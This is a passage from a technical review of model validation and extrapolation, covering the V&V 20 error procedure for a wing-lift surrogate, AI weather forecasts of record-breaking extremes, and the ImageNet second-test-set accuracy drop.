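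The procedure starts with the comparison error, E = S − D, where S is the simulated value and D the measured one. The simulated value differs from the truth for three reasons: the model's equations are imperfect (δ_model), the inputs are slightly wrong (δ_input), and the computer solves the equations only approximately (δ_num). The measured value has an error of its own, δ_D. The true value cancels in the subtraction, which leaves

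E = δ_model + δ_input + δ_num − δ_D.

The engineer wants δ_model, the bias that comes from the simulator's equations at this condition. The other errors are unknown, but the engineer can estimate how large each is likely to be. If they are independent, their standard uncertainties combine into a validation uncertainty:

u_val = √(u_num² + u_input² + u_D²).

The model error then lies within E ± k·u_val. If the combined error roughly follows a normal curve, k = 2 gives about 95 percent confidence.

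Suppose the simulated lift coefficient is 0.84 and the measured one is 0.80, so E = 0.04. With uncertainties of 0.005 for the numerical part, 0.010 for the inputs and 0.010 for the measurement, u_val is 0.015 and the bias lies between 0.01 and 0.07. The simulator therefore very probably predicts too much lift at this condition. Subtracting 0.04, the best estimate of the bias, from the prediction leaves an uncertainty of 0.03 in either direction.

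If E had been 0.01, the interval would have run from −0.02 to 0.04 and included zero. That would be weak evidence that the simulator is accurate, because a less careful experiment gives a wider interval, which is more likely to include zero. *On the Interpretation and Scope of the V&V 20 Standard* (Eça, Dowding and Roache, 2020) stresses that the procedure estimates the model's error and is not a pass/fail test.

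### Where the uncertainties come from

To estimate the numerical part, Kirsch and colleagues repeated the simulations on three grids, halving the width of the cells each time. Call the results S₃ (coarsest), S₂ and S₁ (finest). The rate at which they converge is

p = ln[(S₃ − S₂)/(S₂ − S₁)] / ln 2,

and the numerical uncertainty is F·|S₂ − S₁|/(2ᵖ − 1), where F is a safety factor. If the lift is 0.860, 0.844 and 0.840 on the three grids, each refinement changes the result by a quarter as much as the one before, so p = 2. Further refinements would change it by 0.004/4 + 0.004/16 + …, which adds up to 0.0013. A safety factor of 1.25 raises this to about 0.0017. The factor is 3 when p is far from its theoretical value. The result is already a 95 percent figure, and Kirsch and colleagues use such figures throughout, with no further factor k.

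The uncertainty contributed by the inputs depends on how strongly each input affects the result. The lift coefficient of a thin wing rises by about 0.11 per degree of angle of attack, so an uncertainty of 0.05 degrees in the angle contributes about 0.0055. Kirsch and colleagues left out input uncertainty and warn that it could be significant.

They estimated the measurement part from repeated wind-tunnel runs at almost the same angle, in which lift varied by up to 0.004 and drag by up to 0.0002. Repeated runs cannot reveal an error that all of them share. For example, engineers glue grit to the wing to make the flow turbulent, and how they apply it affects the results. In the slides for a talk on the same work, Kirsch, Fathi and Rider (2024) quote the original wind-tunnel report, which found that grit wrapped around the front edge cut the maximum lift-to-drag ratio by 20 to 30 percent compared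 with grit placed slightly farther back.

For the surrogate, Kirsch and colleagues added a fourth term to the validation uncertainty. They trained and tested the network 100 times, which gave three to seven predictions at each angle, and used the difference between the largest prediction and the average as the term. This difference shows how much the result depends on chance in training. However, the largest of five predictions is not a 95 percent limit, since a sixth would exceed it one time in six. The term also misses any error that all the networks share. If every network overpredicted lift by 0.02, that error would add nothing to the term.

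The extra term makes sense for someone who wants to find the fault in the simulator's equations. For a designer who uses the surrogate, the bias includes both the surrogate's own error and the numerical error in its training data, and the difference f − D already contains both in full. The interval then needs to cover only the measurement error and the uncertainty about the experiment's exact conditions, which in the example would give an uncertainty of 0.014 instead of 0.015.

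### Bias as a function of the condition

V&V 20 produces a separate interval for each tested condition. In 2001 the statisticians Marc Kennedy and Anthony O'Hagan proposed treating the bias as an unknown function of the condition:

D(x) = S(x, θ) + δ(x) + ε.

Here θ stands for coefficients that the analyst adjusts to fit the data, and ε is measurement noise. The discrepancy function δ(x) is reality minus simulation, so it is the bias with its sign reversed. The analyst assumes that δ is a Gaussian process, which means that its values at nearby conditions are similar. A common choice for the correlation between conditions x and x₀ is

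ρ = exp(−(x − x₀)²/(2ℓ²)),

where ℓ sets how quickly the similarity fades. If an exact measurement shows a bias of b₀ at x₀, the estimate at x is ρ·b₀, with a standard deviation of σ√(1 − ρ²), where σ is the typical size of bias that the analyst expected beforehand.

Suppose the measured bias in lift is 0.04 at 6 degrees, with σ = 0.05 and ℓ = 3 degrees. At 7 degrees the estimate is 0.038 with a standard deviation of 0.016. At 12 degrees it is 0.005 with a standard deviation of almost 0.05, so the measurement provides almost no information about the bias at that angle. This behaviour is sensible, but it depends on ℓ and σ, which a handful of experiments cannot determine well.

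The adjustable coefficients also make the discrepancy hard to estimate, because the data determine only the sum of the simulation and the discrepancy. Suppose the true lift is 0.10 per degree and the simulator's formula is θ times the angle. A coefficient of 0.10 with no discrepancy fits the data perfectly, and so does a coefficient of 0.11 with a discrepancy of −0.01 per degree. The choice between them depends on the analyst's prior assumptions. It hardly matters within the tested range, where both versions give the same prediction. Far outside that range, the estimated discrepancy fades to zero and the predictions differ by 10 percent. An independent measurement of θ would resolve the ambiguity.

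Kirsch and colleagues largely avoided this confounding by leaving their turbulence model's coefficients at their default values, although they chose that model partly because it was more accurate in a preliminary comparison. Developers who fine-tune a surrogate on wind-tunnel data face the same problem. Fine-tuning compensates for some of the bias, so they need wind-tunnel data that wasn't used in training to estimate what remains.

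### The area metric

Repeated measurements scatter, and a simulation with uncertain inputs also gives a range of results. The area validation metric compares the two distributions:

A = ∫ |F_S(z) − F_D(z)| dz,

where F_S(z) and F_D(z) are the shares of simulated and measured values that are no greater than z. The result has the same units as the quantity itself. If the simulator gives 0.84 and three measurements give 0.78, 0.80 and 0.82, the area is the average distance, 0.04. An engineer can then widen the prediction by this amount on both sides.

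The metric discards the sign of the error and also responds to differences in spread. If the simulator had given 0.80, its bias would be zero but the area would still be 0.013. The metric is therefore a poor basis for correcting a bias, but it is a reasonable way to widen a prediction when there are too few data to estimate how the bias varies.

### Carrying the bias to an untested condition

Coleman restricts V&V 20 to the tested condition, with a simulation of the experiment as it was actually run. Designers mostly need results for other conditions. Peltier, Ghia and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating Modeling Errors at an Application Point Using Regression*, describe a method for this purpose that is in development as a supplement to the standard. The analyst fits one line through the upper ends of the intervals, E + u_val, and another through the lower ends, E − u_val, giving more weight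 to the more precise tests. The analyst reads off both lines at the new condition and widens the range by

√(u_regr² + u_num²),

where u_regr is the uncertainty of the regression and u_num the numerical uncertainty of the new simulation.

Suppose tests at 0, 2, 4, 6 and 8 degrees give comparison errors in lift of 0.002, 0.008, 0.022, 0.028 and 0.040, each with a validation uncertainty of 0.010. The best line rises by 0.0048 per degree. With a numerical uncertainty of 0.003, the method gives these ranges:

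| Angle | Estimated bias | Range for the bias |
|---|---|---|
| 5 degrees, between the tests | 0.025 | 0.011 to 0.039 |
| 12 degrees, beyond the tests | 0.058 | 0.044 to 0.073 |

These ranges use one standard uncertainty, and 95 percent ranges would be at least twice as wide. The range at 12 degrees is only about 6 percent wider than the one at 5 degrees, even though 12 degrees is well beyond the last test. The calculation assumes that the straight line continues, but above about 10 degrees the air begins to separate from this wing's surface and the lift stops rising steadily. Some of the simulations by Kirsch and colleagues did not converge near 15 degrees. No regression on data from below 10 degrees can predict the bias above that angle, and the same difficulty arises when a weather model is applied to unprecedented heat.

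The evidence is better for predictions between tested conditions. Kirsch and colleagues had wind-tunnel data at a Reynolds number of 4 million, where they had run no simulations. The surrogate was about as accurate there as at the Reynolds numbers it was trained on. They conclude that this should hold for any prediction between training points, but their evidence is limited to one Reynolds number on a wing whose lift and drag vary smoothly. They also found larger uncertainty near the edges of the range.

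In a follow-up, *Wholistic Credibility Assessment of Machine Learning-Based Surrogate Model in an Aerodynamics Application*, Kirsch, Rider and Fathi (2025) trained a surrogate on a much wider range of conditions and applied regression to its validation error. They evaluated the estimated error and its uncertainty on several points kept out of the training data. This test is informative only about conditions at similar distances from the training data, so points held out from the middle of the range cannot show how well the regression works outside it.

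*Assessment of Model Validation, Calibration, and Prediction Approaches*, a 2019 Virginia Tech study, compares the main methods on a problem where the true bias is known. A detailed simulation of a wing with several elements stood in for reality, and the model under test was a much simpler theory of thin wings, so the bias could be calculated at every angle and flap setting. A version of the area metric with confidence intervals for small samples generally did best when data were sparse or the extrapolation was large. The Kennedy and O'Hagan approach did best when there were plenty of data covering the whole application domain. This is expected, since that approach estimates the bias as a whole function, which takes more data than the margin estimated by the area metric. The study tested only one type of wing, though, and the simulation may have been smoother than reality.

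Developers can run the simulator to measure the surrogate's error under as many conditions as they have the computing time for. Krath, Ching and Blonigan fitted a model of this error for flow at hypersonic speeds, more than about five times the speed of sound. They compared ways of choosing the training conditions and found that a D-optimal design, which picks the conditions that make the fitted coefficients as precise as possible, needed the fewest simulations. When they used the same simulations for the surrogate and the error model, they left out one simulation at a time and predicted it from the others. Otherwise, the error model would be fitted to errors at points used to train the surrogate and would underestimate the error elsewhere.

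### Does the procedure transfer to learned models?

V&V 20 works for any model at a tested condition, because the comparison error depends only on the prediction and the measurement. Its use between tested conditions is disputed.

Some computational scientists want to adapt the engineering procedures to scientific machine learning. Developers would state in advance where they will verify, calibrate, validate and use the model. They would then check the code on idealised problems and realistic benchmarks, validate the model against the requirements of its purpose, and document how they collected and processed the data. This documentation matters more than it does for a simulator because the data determine much of the model's behaviour that equations would otherwise determine.

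Aldieri, Babarenda Gamage and colleagues (2025), in *Consensus statement on the credibility assessment of ML predictors*, see a gap in this approach. Their statement, which 35 experts in medical modelling supported, accepts most of the usual steps for learned models, but not the step from tested to untested conditions, which requires the error to vary smoothly. Established science identifies which inputs matter, so they consider this requirement reasonable for a model built on such science, except near the limits of that science. A learned model may use irrelevant inputs, or lack an input that matters because it was "silent", meaning that it barely varied in the training data.

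The 2024 wing surrogate shows how this could happen. All of its training simulations used a Mach number (speed relative to the speed of sound) of 0.15, so the Mach number was not an input. In a standard approximation for subsonic flow, lift is proportional to 1/√(1 − M²), where M is the Mach number. This factor is 1.01 at Mach 0.15 and 1.25 at Mach 0.6. At the same angle and Reynolds number, the surrogate would therefore underpredict lift by about 19 percent at Mach 0.6, and its inputs would not show that the Mach number had changed. This is an example of concept shift. The 2025 study included the Mach number.

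The objection is weaker for surrogates than for the medical models that Aldieri and colleagues consider, because engineers have a complete list of their simulator's settings and can check which ones they never varied. Nobody has such a list for a patient. But the simulator itself may leave out something that matters in reality, and the list of settings would not reveal the omission.

Even with the right inputs, a prediction can be wrong between training points. Some methods have a mathematical bound on this error. With straight-line interpolation between simulations a distance h apart, the prediction differs from the simulator's output by at most Mh²/8, where M is now the largest curvature (second derivative) of the true curve. If simulations are 2 degrees apart and the curvature is at most 0.002 per degree squared, the error is at most 0.001. *Leveraging interpolation models and error bounds*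 (2025) presents several interpolation methods with error bounds that developers can compute or estimate efficiently, and applies them to predicting lift-to-drag ratios from images of wing sections. Such a bound quantifies the smoothness assumption but does not prove it, because calculating the bound requires knowing the maximum curvature.

Aldieri and colleagues propose limiting a model to cases similar to those in its tests and extending its use as developers test it on more varied cases. They also propose adding a safety layer, which compares each new case with the training and test data on as many quantities as possible and warns the user or withholds the prediction if the case looks different. The safety layer would have detected the change in Mach number if someone had recorded the Mach number. However, a model that needs five inputs might then require twenty measurements for every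 case.

Joshua Kaizer, who chairs ASME's subcommittee on machine learning, doubts that learned models need separate treatment. In *Credibility Assessment Framework for Machine Learned Models, Revisited*, he treats physics-based models as a special case of data-driven ones, in which engineers know more than the current data reveal. His framework applies the same axioms to both kinds of model. All of them must hold for a model to be credible, and reviewers judge whether each has reasonable support.

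Both positions count physical knowledge as evidence about untested conditions. Kaizer's has the advantage of not assuming smoothness just because a model contains physics. The boiling models used in reactor safety had physical reasoning behind them, yet reviewers still found hidden regions where their predictions were too high. Turbulence models also contain fitted coefficients. Whichever position they take, engineers should list the quantities that never varied in the data, as Aldieri and colleagues suggest.

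### Standards for machine learning in engineering and aviation

ASME's subcommittee on machine learning, VVUQ 70, has not yet produced a standard. ASME (2026) listed its standards for computational models in a March brochure, and none was specifically for machine learning. The subcommittee is concentrating on a credibility framework for models that predict physical values, and it was due to meet again at ASME's May 2026 symposium. The symposium programme also included talks on expanding V&V 20 and on the predictive capability of learned models in mechanics.

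Aviation regulators have gone further towards binding rules. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) commissioned a two-year project, MLEAP, from Airbus Protect, the testing laboratory LNE and the company Numalis. *Machine Learning Application Approval* (EASA, 2024), the project's final report, covers three uses: transcribing air traffic control instructions, finding damage on aircraft, and avoiding collisions between drones and other aircraft. The collision-avoidance model is a kind of surrogate, because a network has to reproduce large tables of precomputed values. Developers can check the network against every entry in the tables, but this doesn't show whether the tables give the right advice.

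The project's contractors identified more than fifteen factors that affect whether a data set is complete and representative. No method they tested could isolate even a few of these factors, and every method still required expert analysis. The contractors also warn against misunderstanding theoretical bounds on a model's error on new data, since some of the measures behind these bounds are negatively correlated with how well models perform.

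In November 2025 EASA opened a consultation on detailed specifications for trustworthy AI in aviation, which it drafted in response to the EU's AI Act. *EASA Opens First Artificial Intelligence Consultation* (Bailey, 2025) reports that the agency planned a second proposal for 2026 to apply the general framework to the regulations for each area of aviation.

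## AI weather forecasts of record-breaking extremes

People most need a good forecast when a heatwave is hotter than any on record. Forecasters cannot create such a heatwave to test a model, whereas developers of a flow surrogate can run the simulator again at a condition outside the training range.

A numerical weather model divides the atmosphere into cells and solves the equations for air, heat and moisture, step by step from the current state. A learned weather model replaces the equations with a neural network trained on past states of the atmosphere to predict the state a few hours later. The network then takes its own output as the next input until it reaches the forecast date. The training data usually come from 1979 onwards in ERA5, a reconstruction of past weather that the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF) makes by combining observations with a numerical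 model. Learned models therefore still depend on numerical ones for training data and, as *Artificial intelligence pathways from weather to climate* (2026) points out, usually for the starting state of each forecast.

Learned models often beat the best numerical models on average scores, but errors on extremes hardly affect these scores. In *Physics-based models outperform AI weather forecasts of record-breaking extremes*, Zhang, Fischer and colleagues (2026) counted 162,751 cases in 2020, about one in 1,100, in which the temperature in a land grid cell exceeded the local record. If the typical error doubled from 2 to 4 degrees in those cases and stayed at 1 degree in all others, the overall root-mean-square error would rise by only half a percent.

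### Training without the strongest storms

One way to test a model beyond its training range is to narrow that range by removing extreme examples from the training data. Sun, Hassanzadeh and colleagues (2025), in *Can AI weather models predict out-of-distribution gray swan tropical cyclones?*, did this with FourCastNet, an early learned model that takes little enough compute to retrain many times. They measured a cyclone's strength by its lowest air pressure at sea level, which falls as the storm intensifies. They removed every atmospheric state with a pressure below 988 hectopascals (hPa) anywhere in the tropics from the ERA5 data for 1979 to 2015. This removed a quarter of the data and nearly all cyclones of Category 3 or above on the five-step hurricane scale.

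A model might do worse because it has less training data. As a control, Sun and colleagues made a second training set of the same size by removing states at random while keeping all the strong cyclones. A third set lacked strong cyclones only in the western Pacific, and a fourth lacked them only in the North Atlantic. The team trained five networks on each of these four sets and five on the full data, for a total of 25.

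The test cases were 20 cyclones from 2018 to 2023 whose pressure in ERA5 fell below 970 hPa, roughly Category 5. The networks trained on the full or randomly reduced data forecast these storms fairly well but somewhat underpredicted their strength. The networks trained without strong cyclones predicted strengthening for about a day, until the pressure approached 988 hPa. The strengthening then slowed sharply, and the predicted pressure barely fell below 980 hPa. When a forecast started from a storm already past the cut-off, these networks predicted that it would weaken. Yet their average error on global weather and their accuracy on storm tracks were about the same as those of the other networks.

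The networks could transfer some skill from other oceans. Networks trained without strong western Pacific cyclones still predicted that every test storm there would strengthen, and they matched the networks trained on the full data for 3 of the 13 storms. The North Atlantic results were similar. Strong storms outside the tropics did not help, although the training data contained many with pressures below 988 hPa. Those storms draw their energy from temperature contrasts between air masses, and their winds relate to pressure differently than in tropical cyclones. A check on the global range of pressures would therefore not have revealed the missing cyclones, just as checking inputs one at a time can miss an empty region in a reactor model's domain.

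In April 2024, about 60 millimetres of rain fell in 12 hours over the area around Dubai. The training data contained no more than 33 millimetres for that area. Sun, Hassanzadeh and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting regional gray swans via translocation*, found that two learned models, GraphCast and ECMWF's AIFS, predicted more than 50 millimetres five days ahead. To find out how, they continued GraphCast's training on altered data in which similar storms elsewhere never produced more than 30 millimetres. Its forecast for Dubai dropped to just over 30 millimetres, although it still predicted winds and pressures well. They conclude that GraphCast had relied on heavier storms in other regions, which they call translocation, rather than extrapolating from weaker rain in Dubai.

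The experiment supports the first half of that conclusion better than the second. The altered data left out heavy rain and also contained false values, which trained the network to predict at most 30 millimetres from storms with heavy rain. This training could have suppressed an ability to extrapolate that the original network had.

*Generated storm lifecycles fill the rare-event tail of short rainfall records* (2026) reports a withholding experiment with a different outcome. Its model, StormGen, generates possible rainstorms. The developers excluded 96 of the longest and most intense storm periods from training, including Hurricane Harvey, and StormGen still generated many storms beyond the exclusion boundary. Its task was easier than forecasting in one respect, because the developers specified that each storm should be of an extreme type, while a forecasting model has to predict from the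 current weather whether an extreme storm is coming.

### Bias as the margin grows

Zhang and colleagues used naturally occurring records to compare three learned models, GraphCast, Pangu-Weather and FuXi, with HRES, ECMWF's high-resolution numerical forecast. A record was the highest or lowest value in ERA5 for a given grid cell and calendar month between 1979 and 2017, and the test years were 2018 and 2020. Besides the heat records, 2020 had 32,991 cold records and 53,345 wind records. The learned models mostly had lower errors than HRES over all cases, but on the records HRES had the lower root-mean-square error for heat, cold and wind at almost all lead times (the time between making a forecast and the moment it applies to). Its advantage was largest in short-range forecasts.

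The signed error is more informative about the cause. Let r be the old record, y the new value and d = y − r the margin. If a model could never predict more than the old record, its best possible forecast would be r, with an error of

r − y = −d.

If a model's forecasts were capped at the previous record, plotting its signed error against the margin by which the record was broken would give a straight line with a slope of −1. An error unrelated to the margin would give a flat line. The learned models' forecasts were too cool for hot records and too warm for cold ones, and the error grew almost linearly with the margin. HRES had a nearly constant error for cold records and only mildly underpredicted heat and wind. Zhang and colleagues concluded that the learned models behave as if they had a soft cap near the local record.

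The slope, or the increase in underprediction for each extra degree of margin, varies between models and kinds of event. According to *The Recipe Matters More Than the Kitchen* (2026), the slope for AIFS was only about 0.001 in a Pacific Northwest heatwave, but about 0.44 in two cold spells in the United States. A correction for one kind of extreme may therefore be wrong for another.

### Selecting cases by their outcome

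A plot like this can slope downwards even when the forecasts are the best possible. Suppose that on certain days the possible temperatures follow a normal distribution with a mean of 38 °C and a standard deviation of 2 °C, and that the record is 40 °C. The best single forecast is 38 °C, which has zero bias over all such days. The table shows its apparent bias when an analyst keeps only the hottest outcomes.

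| Days kept | Average temperature, °C | Apparent bias, degrees |
|---|---|---|
| All | 38.0 | 0 |
| Above 40 °C | 41.1 | −3.1 |
| Above 42 °C | 42.7 | −4.7 |
| Above 44 °C | 44.6 | −6.6 |

Evaluating a forecast only on days when the outcome exceeded a threshold discards days on which the forecast was too high, so even an ideal forecast appears to underpredict. Van Velthoven, Decancq and colleagues (2026) prove in *Beyond the record* that if μ is the ideal forecast of the mean of the outcome Y, then E[μ − Y | Y > u] is negative for any threshold u that some outcomes exceed and others do not, and raising u can never bring it closer to zero. Underprediction that grows with the threshold is therefore not enough to show that a model cannot extrapolate.

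The size of the effect depends on how predictable the weather is. If forecasts and outcomes both follow normal curves and an ideal forecast explains a share R² of the variance in outcomes, its average error at outcome y is

−(1 − R²)(y − average outcome).

With R² = 0.95, which is plausible for temperature a day or two ahead, selection produces a slope of only −0.05. It would produce a slope of −0.44 only if the forecast explained little more than half of the variance. These estimates are rough because extremes seldom follow a normal distribution, but they suggest that selection matters much more for ten-day forecasts than for two-day forecasts.

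A comparison model on the same cases removes much of the problem. If f and g are the two forecasts, the difference between their biases is

average of (f − y) − average of (g − y) = average of (f − g).

The observed outcomes cancel when one model's errors are subtracted from another's on the same events. If both models had equally good information about the coming weather, selecting record-breaking events affects their biases equally, and any remaining difference needs another explanation.

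Wessel, Spuler and colleagues (2026) object in *Probabilistic AI models outperform numerical weather prediction models* that HRES is the wrong comparison. Developers usually train learned models to minimise squared error, which favours predicting the average of the possible outcomes, whereas HRES simulates one possible outcome. This difference explains why HRES predicts records more often, but not why it had smaller errors on the records that occurred. In the example, a temperature drawn at random from the same curve would also average 38 on the selected days, so it would have the same bias as the ideal forecast and a larger squared error. HRES must have had some other advantage, such as better information, a tendency to forecast temperatures that are too high, or a favourable choice of reference data.

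In *Can We Trust Evaluations of AI Weather Forecasts for Extremes?*, Biegert, Zhang and colleagues (2026) found evidence that HRES forecasts too much extreme heat. Zhang also led the original study. HRES predicted 52 percent more heat records in 2022 than occurred. It missed 47 percent of the actual records, and 65 percent of those it predicted were false alarms. The learned model Aurora missed 73 percent, but only 29 percent of its predicted records were false alarms. For cold and wind, HRES predicted about the right number of records. On a score that counts false alarms, HRES fell behind the learned models at longer lead times. That score is also skewed, since it can penalise a false alarm three times as heavily as a comparable miss.

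The reference data matter even more for temperature. In their main comparison, Zhang and colleagues evaluated the learned models against ERA5, but evaluated HRES against ECMWF's operational analysis, the estimate of current weather from which HRES starts. Van Velthoven and colleagues evaluated all the models against both reference datasets, on a coarser grid. The table gives root-mean-square errors of two-day forecasts for the 2020 records found in ERA5.

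| Model | Heat (°C), against ERA5 | Heat (°C), against operational analysis | Wind (m/s), against ERA5 | Wind (m/s), against operational analysis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HRES | 2.27 | 0.87 | 1.35 | 1.16 |
| GraphCast | 1.42 | 1.40 | 1.59 | 1.51 |
| Pangu-Weather | 1.48 | 1.42 | 1.60 | 1.53 |
| FuXi | 1.42 | 1.49 | 1.50 | 1.43 |

For heat, which model has the lowest error depends on the reference used. HRES has the lowest wind error against either reference, so the original finding is more robust for wind than for heat. Zhang and colleagues had also compared operational versions of HRES and two learned models, using only the operational analysis as the reference. HRES performed best, but that analysis comes from HRES's own system.

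### Probabilistic forecasts in 2026

Many newer learned models produce an ensemble, a set of possible forecasts. The share of these forecasts above the old record gives a probability p that the record will be broken. The Brier score is the average of (p − o)², where o is 1 if the record was broken and 0 if it was not. Because the average includes every case regardless of outcome, the score penalises false alarms as well as misses.

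Learned models now beat ECMWF's numerical ensemble on Brier score for record heat. Wessel and colleagues tested two Google models on 2022 weather over land. For forecasts three days ahead, WeatherNext 2's Brier score was 24 percent better than the numerical ensemble's, and an operational version of GenCast's was 21 percent better. A standard statistical correction improved the numerical ensemble's score by only 14 percent. Between 39 and 45 percent of heat records were hotter than every member of the numerical ensemble, compared with 9 to 17 percent for WeatherNext 2.

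These figures use the operational analysis as the reference, and results against ERA5 were mixed. Against weather station observations, which are a more independent check, both learned models again had better Brier scores than the numerical ensemble. However, about half of the station records still exceeded every ensemble member of the learned models, compared with 62 to 63 percent for the numerical ensemble.

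Van Velthoven and colleagues tested four learned ensembles at increasing margins beyond the record. They used a score that also reflects how far the temperature exceeds a threshold u:

∫ [F(z) − 1{y ≤ z}]² dz, from u upwards,

where F(z) is the forecast probability of a value no higher than z, and 1{y ≤ z} is 1 if the outcome was no higher than z and 0 otherwise. Two days ahead, the learned models' advantage for heat grew from 18–34 percent at the old record to 55–62 percent at two standard deviations beyond it (measured by how much the monthly extreme varies from year to year).

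This growth is weak evidence of an ability to extrapolate. Only 28 cases went that far beyond the record, and the numerical ensemble had predicted such heat about eight times too often. Most of the learned models' gain came from fewer false alarms. On those 28 cases, WeatherNext 2's full forecast distribution scored 18 percent worse than the numerical ensemble's. The evidence for cold is stronger, because all four models also did better on the extremes that occurred. For wind, most of the learned models lost their advantage at large margins and long lead times.

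Forecasts of tropical cyclones have also improved. *Can AI Forecast the Extremes?* (2026) tested two operational learned models on 178 cyclones and found that they improved on ECMWF's ensemble more near the storms than globally. *Operational tropical cyclone forecasting with AI* presents a learned model, trained partly on a dedicated cyclone database, that predicts intensity better than specialised regional models.

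These results are consistent with the failure of the networks trained without strong cyclones. A heat record in one place may be ordinary somewhere else, so a model can predict it by translocation. Sun and colleagues distinguish such regional extremes from global ones, which are stronger than any similar event anywhere in the training data. The 2026 comparisons mostly test regional extremes.

### Applying the method to other models

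The same experiment works for any model that its developers can retrain. They train one model without any data beyond a cut-off, and a control model on an equally large set that includes that range. They then plot the signed errors of both models against the distance beyond the cut-off, along with those of a model that does not depend on the withheld data, such as a physical simulation. Faulty measurements or selection by outcome will affect all three curves, while an error due to the missing range will appear only in the curve for the model trained without it.

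Where possible, developers should apply the cut-off to an input known in advance, such as the pressure in a boiling test or the angle of a wing. This avoids selecting cases by outcome, so the curve estimates the bias directly, as the discrepancy function does for a flow simulation. If the cut-off has to apply to the outcome, as with record heat, developers can instead select cases by the forecast or score probabilities over all cases.

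The cyclone experiment measured the error of a model retrained with an artificial cut-off in its training data. The typical forecast levelled off near 980 hPa while the storms fell below 970 hPa, so the error was at least about 10 hPa at 18 hPa beyond the cut-off. The model in actual use was trained on data that include stronger storms. Applying the same error curve beyond the limit of those data assumes that the error grows in the same way, which nobody can check until a storm beyond that limit occurs.

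## The drop in accuracy on ImageNet's second test set

Image classifiers have lost accuracy even when researchers tried to keep the test conditions the same. The best-known case involves ImageNet, a collection of web photographs that each carry one of 1,000 labels, such as "goldfish" or "throne". For almost a decade, developers compared their models on the same 50,000 test photographs, and many also used those photographs to tune their models. Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019), in *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, built a second test set to check whether the published accuracies would hold on new pictures.

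The team that built the second test set followed the original procedure as closely as they could. They took photographs from the same website, Flickr, and from a similar period. Paid workers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk saw grids of 48 pictures and picked out those that showed a given object. The share of workers who pick a picture is its selection frequency. The grids also contained some of the old test pictures, so the team could estimate selection frequencies for the old test set. For each label, they chose ten new pictures whose selection frequencies followed the same distribution as those of the old ones, which gave 10,000 pictures.

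Every model did worse on the new pictures, most by 11 to 14 percentage points. The best model fell from 82.9 to 72.2 percent accuracy, and AlexNet, a much older neural network, fell from 56.5 to 44.0 percent. On a more lenient score, which counts an answer as correct if the right label is among the model's top five guesses, the best model's drop equaled about five years of progress. The ranking of the models hardly changed.

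### Three possible causes

Let R̂_old and R̂_new be a model's measured errors on the two test sets, and R_old and R_new its true errors on the two populations of pictures behind them. Recht and colleagues split the increase in error into three parts:

R̂_new − R̂_old = (R_old − R̂_old) + (R_new − R_old) + (R̂_new − R_new).

The last part is sampling error. With 10,000 pictures, a 95 percent confidence interval extends at most about one point on either side of the measured accuracy, so chance cannot explain a drop of 11 points.

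The first part is the effect of test-set reuse, the optimistic estimation bias that comes from tuning models on the old pictures. Later models result from more rounds of such tuning, so they should lose the most on new pictures. Recht and colleagues found the opposite. In percent, a model's new accuracy was roughly

new = 1.11 × old − 20.2,

so each point gained on the old test set brought slightly more than a point on the new one. They also rebuilt the test set of CIFAR-10, a collection of much smaller pictures, and found an even steeper slope of 1.69. This is good evidence against reuse that grows worse over time. As they acknowledge, it does not exclude a penalty that is about the same for every model.

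That leaves the middle part, the distribution gap, as their main explanation. To test how much the choice of pictures matters, they built two more test sets from the same pool.

| How the team chose the new pictures | Average selection frequency, percent | Average change in accuracy, points |
|---|---|---|
| Same distribution as the old test set | 73 | −11.8 |
| Selection frequency of at least 70 percent | 85 | −3.2 |
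| Highest selection frequencies | 93 | +2.1 |

The choice of pictures clearly has a large effect. However, the old test pictures had an average selection frequency of 71 percent in the same experiment, so the matched set should have been slightly easier than the old one. Accuracy on it was instead almost 12 points lower.

### How matching made the pictures harder

In *Identifying Statistical Bias in Dataset Replication*, Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2020) traced most of the drop in accuracy to the step that matched the two test sets by selection frequency. Only about ten workers had judged each picture, so its measured selection frequency was a noisy estimate of the share of workers who would select it if an unlimited number judged it.

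Suppose there are only two kinds of picture. Workers pick easy ones 90 percent of the time and hard ones 60 percent of the time. ImageNet's creators had already filtered their pictures, so 80 percent of the old test set is easy, compared with only 30 percent of the unfiltered Flickr pool. Now take the pictures that exactly 8 of 10 workers picked. An easy picture gets this score with probability 0.194 and a hard one with probability 0.121. Among old pictures with this score, the share of easy ones is

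0.8 × 0.194 / (0.8 × 0.194 + 0.2 × 0.121) = 86 percent.

The same calculation for the Flickr pictures gives 41 percent. Both groups have a measured frequency of 80 percent, but the true average is 86 percent for the old group and 72 percent for the new one. If ten new workers judged the pictures, each group's average would move towards that of the population it came from, an effect called regression to the mean. A classifier that gets 85 percent of easy pictures and 50 percent of hard ones right would score about 80 percent on the old group and 64 percent on the new one, even though its accuracy on each kind of picture is the same in both groups.

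More workers reduce the bias. If 32 of 40 workers had picked each picture, the true averages would be 89 and 82 percent. Engstrom and colleagues derive a formula for a model in which true frequencies follow beta distributions, a flexible family of curves between 0 and 1. If α and β describe the shape of the pool's distribution and n workers see each picture, the matched set is a mixture in which the intended distribution has weight n/(n + α + β) and the unfiltered pool has the rest. For α = β = 2 and ten workers, 29 percent of the matched set effectively comes from the unfiltered pool.

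To check this explanation, Engstrom and colleagues had 40 workers judge each picture from the new test set and from part of the old one. The workers could not tell which set a picture came from. The average selection frequency was 85.2 percent for the old pictures and 80.7 percent for the new ones. Both figures are higher than in 2019, probably because the team accepted only workers with good records. The original 2019 data also supported the explanation. When the team repeated the matching with those data, using five workers per picture instead of ten, the drop in accuracy grew from 12 to 14 points.

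They then estimated what accuracy on the new pictures would be if the selection frequencies really matched. The simplest method is to reweight, as for any covariate shift, by averaging the new set's accuracy at each selection frequency, weighted by how common that frequency is in the old set. This correction is incomplete because a frequency measured from 40 workers is still noisy. A second method, the jackknife, leaves out one worker at a time to see how the estimate depends on the number of workers, then uses the result to remove most of the remaining bias. A third fits curves to the distribution of true frequencies and to the accuracy at each one.

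| Correction | Remaining drop in accuracy, points |
|---|---|
| None | 11.7 |
| Reweighting by measured frequencies | 5.7 |
| Reweighting with the jackknife | 4.6 |
| Fitted curves for true frequencies | 3.6 |

The last figure has an uncertainty of ±1.5 points. It may still include some bias from the replication, because the method ignores differences between workers, some of whom select more pictures than others regardless of content. The old pictures had also passed two rounds of judging, years apart, while the new ones had passed only the second.

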